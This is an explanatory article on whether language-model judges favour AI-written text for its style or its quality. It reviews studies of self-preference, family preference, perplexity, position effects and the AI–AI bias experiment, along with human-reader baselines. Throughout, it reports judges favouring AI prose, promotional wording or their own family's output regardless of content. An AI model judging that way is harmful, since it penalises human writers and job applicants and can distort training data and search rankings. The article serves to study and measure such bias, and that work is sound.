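# Do language models prefer AI-written text for its style or its quality?

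## The question and the basic terms

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge text as well as write it. Developers use them to grade the answers of other models, and companies use them to sort job applications and rate search results. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Language models also write much of the text that judges read, and in many experiments judges choose this text more often than text written by people.

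The judge may pick AI-written text because the text is better. It may also reward some habit of style, favour text that it finds easy to predict, or pick whatever came first in the prompt. The difference matters because a judge is right to pick an AI-written abstract for its clarity, but picking one for a familiar turn of phrase is unfair to people who write well without a model.

### How a model judges text

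The judge receives a prompt containing instructions and some text, and its reply is the verdict. In single scoring, the prompt contains one text. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge has to give its reasoning and then rate the text from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two texts, A and B, and the judge has to pick the better one.

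Researchers can also use the probabilities a judge assigns to each answer instead of its written answer. If a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, its confidence in A is 0.6 divided by their sum, 0.8, which is 0.75. This measure shows preferences too weak to change the written answer.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of the method. They noted that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to drift when the judge model changes. Their main result was that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Such percentages somewhat overstate the judge's reliability, because two raters will often agree by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes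 (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on the same kind of question and found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Judges are cheap and fast, and they have spread well beyond the ranking of chatbots:

- In training, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has Claude rank possible responses, and can use the rankings to train later models. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a judge that compares pairs of documents and picks the one more useful as training material.
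- In screening, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) puts the share of employers who filter or rank candidates with AI tools at roughly 90%, though with the word "allegedly" attached. The AAAI conference, a large AI research meeting, gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Those reviews were extra input for the human reviewers.
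- In search, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Search Relevance*, trained a small Apple model on human relevance ratings, had it label millions of pairs of queries and apps, and used the labels to train the App Store's ranking system. Pinterest uses model verdicts to measure how changes to its live search engine affect relevance, as *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes.

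A quirk in a judge may therefore affect the next model's training data, or the order in which millions of people see their search results.

### Three preferences that are easy to confuse

"Preference" in this literature means a pattern in a judge's choices. It implies nothing about what the model wants or knows.

AI-for-AI preference is a judge's tendency to choose text by any language model over text by a human. For example, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that models recommended products more often when a model had written the description.

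Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries. There is a neat way to see the effect here without asking any human. Suppose GPT-4 and Llama 2 both judge the same pairs, each pair holding one summary by each of them. If they applied the same standard, GPT-4's average confidence in its own summaries and Llama 2's in its own would add up to 1. In the experiment the sums came to more than 1, so the models disagreed, and each leaned towards its own side. (They might still have disagreed honestly. A model that thinks short summaries are best will presumably write short ones and then approve of them.)

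Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from models of the same developer and series as itself. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged one another's answers, and no judge saw its own text. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen family received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three judges.

A model can show one of these preferences without showing the others. When GPT-4 picks its own product description over a human one, all three preferences predict that choice, so it can't distinguish between them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed results from Laurito and colleagues, in which the same five models had served as writers and judges. Żatuchin estimated how attractive each writer's text was to judges overall and how much each judge favoured AI text in general,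 then checked whether judges favoured their own text beyond that. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the design had a 97% chance of detecting a true extra of five points. The judges strongly preferred AI text to human text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands; the counts behind the result are public.

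Family preference can also occur without self-preference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-preference in two older Claude models, yet Claude judges in general scored other Claude models higher than human ratings of the same answers would justify. Preferences can even go in opposite directions. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares ordinary models, which write one token after another, with diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. Five of its six judges favoured their own outputs, but two of the six marked down answers from their own type of model. An experiment on one of these preferences is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

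### Perplexity

One candidate explanation for all three preferences is familiarity, and the usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how poorly those predictions fit a given text. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

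where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it.

Suppose a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693 and −1.386, and their average is −1.040. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, here about 2.83. This is equivalent to choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. If the model gave every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1, the minimum.

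Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can have low perplexity for one judge and high perplexity for another. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. Text from other models in the same family tends to have low perplexity for it too. Awuni and colleagues measured an average log-probability of −0.69 per token for text from a judge's own family and −1.38 for text from another family, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

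A judge that simply favoured predictable text would therefore show self-preference and family preference without recognising any author. It would also favour plenty of human-written text, such as the Lord's Prayer, which is very predictable to most models.

### Position effects and counterbalancing

A position effect is a judge's tendency to choose an option because it comes first or second. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice to get pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%, and mostly picked the first answer. When Panickssery and colleagues had models compare news summaries, swapping the order reversed GPT-4's verdict in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

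Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their choice. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, and found a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Asking a judge the same question again doesn't expose the problem, since Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in their study and also had the largest position effect.

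The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing the judge each pair in both orders and combining the two verdicts. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if an answer won in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the two confidence scores. With either method, a judge that always picks the first option ends up at 50%, so position alone can't create a preference for AI text.

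Position bias can still hide a preference for AI-written text when the experimenter counterbalances the order, showing each text first equally often. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% chooses the AI-written text nine times out of ten. After counterbalancing, the AI-written text gets half of the 80%, or 40 points, plus 18 points from the rest. The experimenter measures a preference of 58%, although the judge chose the AI-written text in 90% of the choices it based on content.

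### Why a raw preference settles so little

Suppose a judge chooses the AI-written text in 70 of 100 pairs. The AI-written text may have been better in exactly those 70. Or the two texts may have been equally good in every pair, and the judge chose the one with tidier formatting or lower perplexity. If nobody balanced the order, it's also possible that the judge always chose the first text and the AI-written text came first in 70 pairs.

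Counterbalancing rules out that last possibility. The others are much harder to separate, because the source of a text affects its style, length, predictability and quality together. When a model rewrites a product description, it may tighten the prose, add a feature list, drop a joke and fix a confusing sentence. An experimenter who compares the two versions is therefore comparing texts that differ in several ways besides their author.

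The absence of a raw preference also doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated judge whose score for a text is 0.8 times the text's true quality, plus a bonus of 0.25 if the judge wrote it. When its own text and a rival's both have a quality of 0.5, it gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the rival's, so the gap equals the bias. If its own text is worse by about 0.31, the two scores are equal, even though the bias is still 0.25. If its own text is better by about 0.31, the gap is 0.5, twice the size of the bias.

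"Style or quality" is also a less clean choice than it sounds, since style can play three different roles in a verdict.

Style can be part of quality. Clarity, for example, depends on wording and layout, and the sample prompt makes it an explicit criterion, so a judge that rewards clear text is following instructions.

Style can also be evidence of quality. Long answers often contain more of what the reader needs, so length is a reasonable clue even if nobody values it for itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once they controlled for human ratings of the same answers. The judges seem to have rewarded length about as much as people did, which is reassuring if people had good reasons for favoring longer answers.

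Style can also be an irrelevant cue. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added to each a reworded copy of its own list, which made the answer longer without telling the reader anything new. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

A stylistic marker is a feature of wording, length or layout that correlates with who wrote a text and can change while the content stays the same. A judge's response to a marker doesn't show which role the marker played. Results also don't carry over well from one judge to another. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in their 21 judges, though they used a single prompt template and warn against generalising. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias towards long answers differs between model families.

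In an early report from 2023, Zheng and colleagues described position, verbosity and "self-enhancement" effects (the last is their name for self-preference). They did not reach a conclusion on self-enhancement. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited. These figures are also dated, since newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. The team wrote that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is still true.

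### Four kinds of control

Researchers have four main ways to pull the explanations apart:

- A quality standard: check the verdicts against something independent, such as a verified answer, human readers or other models.
- Matched comparisons: compare texts that are equal in content or quality, or show the same text to different judges.
- Changing one feature at a time: alter the wording or the stated author, and leave everything else alone.
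- Statistical adjustment: estimate the quality of the texts and the strictness of the judges, and see what preference remains.

The last of these is already in routine use. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, uses Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges, and its analysis adjusts for how strict each judge is and how often each model fails. After this adjustment, judges were still modestly more lenient towards answers from their own model family.

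The most common quality standard for comparing human and AI text is a human baseline, which is how often people choose the AI-written text in the same pairs without knowing who wrote what. Suppose a language model judge chooses the AI text 70% of the time. If people do too, the judge's preference may simply reflect sound judgement. If people choose it only half the time, bias is the obvious explanation for the 20-point gap, but the judge may also have detected something that people missed.

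## Product, paper and film choices: the AI–AI bias experiment

The term "AI–AI bias" comes from an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in July 2025. They took the design from research on hiring discrimination. In a classic study, researchers sent Swedish employers job applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded Swedish or Arab, so any difference in how employers responded had to come from the name.

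Laurito and colleagues asked whether language models would discriminate in a similar way against goods that a person had described. They never told the judging model who wrote each text, so it could react only to the writing. The team therefore had to vary the whole text, which changes much more than varying a name does. Most objections to the experiment start from this difference.

### How the experiment worked

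The team collected 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific paper abstracts and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models wrote their own versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models also acted as judges, giving 25 pairings of writer and judge for each type of item. Żatuchin later reproduced all 75 published values from the team's public records, though every run on papers covered 93 papers, not 100.

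For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features. The writing model then used this list and the product's title to write an advertisement, with instructions to make it attractive to buyers. For papers, the writing model read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one. Its prompt included a target length, because without one the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, the writing model got only the title and the year.

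Each judge then saw the human text and the AI text for the same item, once in each order. For products, the judge chose which one to recommend to a client, and the prompt required a choice "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". For papers, it chose which of two belonged in a literature review that had room for only one. For films, it chose which one to recommend for purchase. The judge replied in free text, and a second query extracted its choice. The percentages exclude answers with no clear choice.

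The team cleverly worded these prompts so that the judge had to choose between products. Both texts described the same product, so the judge had no good reason to favour either. If the team had asked which description was better written, "GPT-4 writes better descriptions" would have fully explained the result.

A forced choice measures how consistently a judge prefers AI text, but not how strongly. Suppose a judge considers two kettles equally good and picks the one with the smoother description. It will choose the AI text nearly every time, and the experiment will record a preference close to 100%. The same judge might still always choose a good kettle with a clumsy description over a bad one with a polished description. This experiment can't test that, because the two products never differed.

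### The results

For a human baseline, the team recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, six for each type of item. They made the same kind of choice as the models without knowing who had written each text, and the AI-written texts they saw came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written text.

| Writer | Item | People | Models | Gap (points) |
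|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product result was very different from the paper and film results. People usually passed over the AI-written product descriptions, while models usually chose them. For papers and films, people were split almost evenly or favored the AI text, and the models mostly favored it more strongly.

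The judges also agreed with one another. According to Żatuchin, each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%, so their choices depended a good deal on which model had written the text. The two OpenAI models showed no sign of favouring each other's texts, which they chose slightly less often than the general pattern predicted, but one pair is too little evidence to settle whether models prefer text from their own family.

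The film figures are the least reliable. The team ran GPT-3.5 as the judge of GPT-4's film summaries three times, and the AI share was 54%, then 66%, then 70%, which is the published figure. The number of unusable answers also rose, from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500.

### Can people set the limit on quality?

Laurito and colleagues knew that the AI texts might simply be better, so they used human choices as a baseline. They argue that if something about the prose really does indicate a better product, people should notice it too, so the rate at which people prefer the AI texts gives a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference comes from genuine signs of quality. They count any preference beyond that limit as bias.

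Comparing models with people reveals bias only if people read at least as well as the models. People and models might apply the same standard, which favours GPT-4's abstract in 78% of pairs, but people might get bored and answer half the questions at random. People would then choose GPT-4's abstract in 64% of pairs, the average of 50% and 78%. They actually chose it in 61%. The same calculation for GPT-4's film summaries gives 60%, and the actual figure was 58%. Inattentive readers could therefore produce the gaps for papers and films without any bias in the models.

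Random answers can't explain the product result, because they pull a rate towards 50% and people chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time. To defend the models' choices, one would have to argue that people noticed the signs of quality but took them for signs of poor quality. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Laurito and colleagues allowed for something like this, writing that the models might be "superhuman" shoppers, but they considered a bias more likely. That seems right, since both descriptions were of the same product.

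The preprint counted human and model answers differently. People could answer "no preference", and the team kept those answers in the total when it worked out percentages, but it dropped the models' unclear answers. Removing "no preference" from the preprint's raw human tallies raises the share of people choosing GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, and GPT-3.5's from 46% to 53%. The eight model judges in the preprint averaged 73% and 58%, so the gaps between models and people for papers shrink from about 13 and 12 points to about 8 and 5. The product gaps hardly change, from 55 and 37 points to 53 and 33.

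An 8-point gap is small for a test with only six readers. If each made a sixth of the choices, one reader who picked the AI text 50 points more often than the others would raise the human baseline by about 8 points. The team called its human test preliminary, and studies with more readers would give a more reliable baseline.

People and models may also have answered slightly different questions. According to the preprint, people chose the descriptions they preferred, but according to the journal version, they chose the item. Someone can like a description without wanting the product, so if the preprint's wording is accurate, the human baseline measures which writing people liked, while the model rate measures something closer to which product the model would buy.

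*Judging the Judges* applied the same kind of baseline to a much narrower question, whether judges prefer text with markdown (a simple notation for headings, bold type and bullet points). Two annotators preferred the version with markdown in 57% of verdicts on 30 pairs. Four of five model judges exceeded that by 17 to 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o stayed close to it. A human baseline can therefore provide evidence against bias in a judge as well as for it, but this sample was also tiny.

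### Did the paired texts have the same content?

The argument for bias depends on the two texts in a pair conveying the same information about the item. Yu (2025) questioned this in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the same journal. Human texts, especially amateur ones, may seem less polished, so part of the measured bias could be a real difference in quality. Yu suggested using expert-written human texts or controlling for prose quality.

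In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, because online sellers often hire professionals and academics put great effort into their abstracts. Kulveit and colleagues made a weaker claim about the Wikipedia summaries, which volunteers write. Even if sellers often hire professionals, the sellers of these 109 products may not have. The human baseline is a better answer to Yu et al., because people probably wouldn't have chosen the human product descriptions over GPT-4's so often if those descriptions had been amateurish.

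Polish is only part of the problem, because the three types of item also gave the writing models very different amounts to go on.

Of the three kinds of text, the product descriptions are the most likely to match in content. The model wrote each AI version from facts that GPT-4 had found in the human version, so the AI version shouldn't contain any true feature that the human version lacked. It could still omit a drawback or invent an advantage. In notes published with their code, Laurito and colleagues say they tried two other methods before settling on this one. They first had the model write from the title alone, but the human and AI descriptions then listed different features. They also tried giving the model the full human description, but worried that its prose would influence the model's.

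For papers, the AI version may well have been more informative, because the writing model was given the whole paper and could include a result that the human author had left out. A judge choosing papers for a literature review is right to care about that information.

The film summaries had the weakest control because the team used a method it had abandoned in the product experiment. The model got only a title and a year, so it had to recall the plot from its training. It may skip the ending, include a subplot that the Wikipedia text omits, or get the story wrong. The judge might then choose a summary because its plot is more exciting or because it gives less away, which has little to do with who wrote it.

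Even when two product descriptions contain the same facts, one can be a stronger sales pitch. The AI writers were told to attract buyers, and the team noticed that their descriptions were overstated compared with the human ones. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested which software tools AI agents pick when each tool comes with a description by its provider. Adding unverifiable praise, such as "world-class", raised the share of trials in which agents picked the praised tool by about 43 percentage points. So the AI judges in the product experiment may have favored sales language that put people off. That would still be a defect in a shopping assistant, but a human copywriter could exploit it just as well as GPT-4.

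Laurito and colleagues partly tested this idea in the preprint by also generating product listings with a plainer prompt, which gave no title and didn't mention attracting buyers. Averaged over the eight judges, the preference for GPT-4's text was 83% with either prompt. For GPT-3.5's text, it fell from 67% to 61% with the plainer prompt. The instruction to advertise therefore explains little of the GPT-4 result. But GPT-4 may write like an advertiser without being told to, and the team didn't measure how promotional the texts were.

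### What position hid

In the journal version, the team reported first-item rates for judges reading GPT-4's texts. Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73.2% of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film 73.5% of the time. Many of the other rates were close to half, and Qwen2.5 leaned the other way on papers, picking the first one only 40.2% of the time. (For GPT-3.5 on products the article contradicts itself, with about 69% in the text and 46.6% in the table.)

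Such habits can hide a preference for AI text even after counterbalancing, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let p be the share of items that the judge decides by position alone, and c the share of the remaining items in which it chooses the AI text. The experiment then records

$$\text{measured preference} = \frac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,c$$

In the authors' example, p is 0.8 and c is 0.9, so a preference of 90% shows up as 58%.

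Żatuchin found that this had happened on a large scale. In the 27 runs where the public records include position, the share of items that the judge decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. The most striking case is Llama 3.1 judging the product descriptions it had written itself. It chose them 63% of the time, while the other four judges chose the same descriptions about 83% of the time. It looks as if Llama disliked its own writing. But position decided 72% of the items for Llama and only 26% for the others. Putting Llama's numbers into the formula gives

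$$c = \frac{0.63 - 0.36}{0.28} \approx 0.96$$

and the same calculation for the other judges gives about 0.95. The apparent dislike was entirely a position effect.

However, the 96% figure covers only the 28% of items where Llama chose the same text after the two swapped places, so it shouldn't be taken as Llama's true preference. Those are presumably the items where its preference was strongest. On the rest, its preference may have been weak or absent. Laurito and colleagues are right that correcting for position could strengthen their result for some models, but the size of the correction depends on what one assumes about the items where the choice changed with position.

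### From "inconclusive" to three positive results

The 2024 preprint covered only products and papers, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the writers. Its title, *Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content*, suggested self-preference, but the experiment did not show that. Laurito and colleagues found clear discrimination for products but called the paper result "inconclusive". People had also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, so the models might simply be better than humans at writing them. They added that style is a fairer clue for papers than for products, because an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing.

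The journal version reports a moderate-to-strong preference in all three experiments and strong evidence of bias overall, and it no longer uses the word "inconclusive". The human figures for papers barely changed, from 60% to 61% for GPT-4's abstracts and from 46% to 49% for GPT-3.5's. The difference is mainly in interpretation, because the preprint treated a human preference for the AI text as a reason for caution, while the journal version required only that the models' preference be stronger than the humans'.

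The earlier reading is better supported. If people also favour GPT-4's abstracts, quality may explain the models' preference. The gap between the models' preference and people's can't rule this out, because it depends on six readers and on how one counts "no preference". By the same reasoning, the film result is inconclusive, so only the product result is clear.

The journal version measures AI–AI bias as how much more often models choose the AI text than people do, and Kulveit and colleagues kept this definition in their reply to Yu. Anyone can measure bias this way, but the definition also counts it as bias when a model chooses a text for a real strength that people miss. They defended the human standard by arguing that "effective" writing has no clear meaning unless it means effective for people. That argument is fair for advertisements but less convincing for a literature review, where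 a specialist could check whether the chosen paper belonged there.

### What the judges may have reacted to

Yu also doubted that "identity" was the right word. The judges never learned who wrote the texts, so they may have responded to surface patterns of style without detecting an AI author. Kulveit and colleagues accepted that this was possible and described it as a halo effect, in which a judge's good impression of characteristic AI prose carries over to the product. They maintained that this is still faulty reasoning, because the style of a description is no evidence that the product is better, and that the effect harms people who write for themselves just as much.

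Laurito and colleagues left open the more troubling possibility that what looks like a bias against humans in general is partly a familiar bias against marginalised groups. Human writing sometimes contains signs of the writer's race, class, gender or nationality, which language models are known to react to, and AI prose mostly lacks these signs. The researchers suspected a combination of this bias and a separate reaction to AI prose, but said their data couldn't tell the two apart.

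The distinction would matter in practice because, if the judges react to signs of social identity, the penalty falls hardest on people who already face discrimination. The authors point out that these people may also have the least access to the best models. The experiment was poorly suited to detecting this effect, since professional product copy, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia articles with many editors probably show fewer traces of a writer's background than, say, a cover letter does. A direct test would need human texts that differ in these traces but have the same content.

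### Newer models

The five models in the experiment are several generations old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and none came out after 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Several later studies are similar, but their results conflict.

The largest gap between human and model judgments is in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compared literature reviews by humans and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human reviews first, but a Qwen judge that had not been calibrated against the experts gave those reviews an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that wide means the lower-rated side almost never wins. The experts knew the subject, unlike the assistants who judged abstracts for Laurito and colleagues, so it is harder to argue that the experts missed quality the judge detected.

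One study of fiction found a similar result. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a blind test in which a model judge gave AI-written stories perfect scores for originality, value and several other qualities, whichever model had written them, so those scores did not distinguish between the stories. Human ratings of the same stories were very different. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) also used literary passages with no author named, but there the models chose the AI passage 49.5% of the time, which shows no preference. One possible reason for the difference is that these models had to choose between two passages, while the story judge gave scores and could rate all AI text highly.

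Results on news and document summaries are just as divided. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges preferred AI summaries to human ones, even when the AI summaries came from models smaller than the judges, and that this preference grew as the two summaries shared fewer words. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models scored summaries without judging their own. All five favoured the human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, as did human readers. The AI summaries caught up only on coherence and conciseness, where several matched or slightly beat the human ones. AI-written text therefore lost its advantage when judges scored content separately. Laurito and colleagues asked for a single overall choice, which didn't require judges to consider content apart from the prose.

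## What human readers prefer, and whether they can set the standard

Laurito and colleagues would have had a more precise human baseline with more than 13 research assistants, but it would still have depended on who the assistants were. In the largest experiment of this kind on fiction, readers with different training disagreed about whether the AI-written text was better or worse.

### Trained readers and general readers

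For that experiment, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited writers with an MFA (Master of Fine Arts), the highest American degree in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, following the same detailed instructions about the content.

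Two groups then read the excerpts in pairs, one written by a person and one by a model, in random order and without being told which was which. One group was 28 readers with MFA training. The other was 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The readers made 10,920 judgments about which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

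In the first condition, the models worked from a prompt with instructions and a few examples. In the second, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The table shows the results for both. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI text, and agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio, quality | AI chosen for quality | Odds ratio, style | Agreement on quality |
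|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | about 57% | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 0.12 |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because they compare two sets of odds. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds for the AI excerpt are p/(1−p) and the odds for the human one are (1−p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

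$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The paper gives both figures for the fine-tuned model, and they fit this formula, which converts a probability of 0.70 to 5.44, close to the published 5.42. By the same formula, the trained readers' 0.13 for prompted text means that they chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their preference for human text as six- to eightfold, which is correct for odds, but these readers chose the human excerpt for quality a little under three times as often as the AI one.

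That is still a strong preference. The general readers, by contrast, saw no difference in how well people and prompted models imitated the authors, and they tended to think the models wrote better.

The general readers also barely agreed with one another. If readers choose the two options about equally often, an agreement of 0.08 means that two readers give the same answer on about 54 pairs in 100, compared with 50 if they chose at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because tastes differ, but careless answers would also produce it. Carelessness can't be the only cause, because purely random answers would have left the AI share at 50%, and the observed 57% is well outside the margin of error.

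Low agreement among readers affects an average less than it affects a verdict on a particular text. If the agreement figure is treated as a correlation between readers, the standard formula for pooling raters implies that about eight general readers together are as consistent as one trained reader. A large group of general readers can therefore show how often people choose AI text overall, even though one or two of them can't show which excerpt in a pair is better.

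The trained readers' consistency doesn't make them right either. They had written the human excerpts themselves, although nobody judged their own, and had trained in similar programmes. Their preference for human text may therefore partly reflect a shared taste, which would be a human version of family preference. Some may also have guessed which excerpts came from a model and marked them down for it.

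### What fine-tuning changed

After the model was fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI text for quality as well as style. The trained readers chose it 58% of the time, up from about 27%, and agreed more with one another about which excerpt was better. With both groups pooled, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of 30 authors, and clearly beat the human writers for 21. The amount of text an author had published made little difference. The median cost per author was $81.

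Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of stylistic quirks that give AI text away. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When trained readers chose between prompted and human-written excerpts for quality, an excerpt with a detection score of 0 had about 7.5 times the odds of being chosen as one with a score of 1.

The factor of 7.5 mostly repeats the main result, an odds ratio of 0.13, which is a factor of about 7.7 in favour of human text. The detector, Pangram, flagged nearly every prompted excerpt and no human ones, so its score separated the two groups almost perfectly. The factor of 7.5 therefore adds little evidence that trained readers disliked whatever the detector picks up.

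The team also tested whether measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, could explain the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices. These features accounted for 16.4% of the link before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards. Clichés and similar markers probably did put trained readers off, but most of the link remains unexplained. Fine-tuning on a prize-winning author's books may also have improved the model's rhythm or choice of detail.

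Style and quality are hard to separate in literary fiction, so this change may be one of quality too, even though the writing task stayed the same. Word choice is a large part of why people read Han Kang, and a model that improves its sentences has improved the text.

### General readers and short stories

General readers also preferred AI-written fiction in *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), a Villanova University study that had people rate whole short stories for quality and for how absorbing they were. In the published version, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement (Il Foglio, *If the stories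 written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes*, 2026).

This comparison wasn't blind. Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that the story was by a human and the other half that it was by ChatGPT, and some of these labels were false. Readers gave higher ratings to stories with a human label, but because the labels were split evenly, they shouldn't favour either type of story on average.

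The small number of stories is a bigger weakness. With 1,682 readers, the study measures quite precisely how people feel about these six stories, but if one of the three human stories happened to be dull, the human average would fall no matter how many readers took part. The fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is stronger in this respect because its excerpts imitated 50 different authors.

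In two further experiments, 905 people read one story of each kind and tried to pick the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and if about half of the 905 people took part in the experiment with the 40% score, chance would very rarely produce a score that low. Many readers must have noticed a real difference between the stories but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they assumed the story they liked more was the human one.

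People who said they knew AI systems well did better at this task, but people who said they knew fiction well did not. Knowing fiction well is evidently not equivalent to the MFA group's training, so researchers can't establish an expert baseline by asking volunteers how well they know fiction.

Cameron Jones, a psychologist who did not work on the study, suggests in Il Foglio that models learn to behave like an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost everyone. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who similarly calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Vara means this as a criticism, since great characters aren't polite and great plots aren't predictable. If both are right, general and trained readers may notice the same qualities in AI prose but disagree about whether they are good.

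### Scientific writing that a model has edited

A scientific abstract has a more definite purpose than a short story, so readers might agree more about what makes a good one. Two studies asked specialists about scientific text, and both included the common case where a person writes the text and a model edits it.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, took 150 machine learning papers from the three years before ChatGPT's release and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, a rewrite of it by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and a new abstract that the same model wrote from the full paper. The team asked 69 readers, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one, to rate abstracts on statements such as "The abstract uses clear language."

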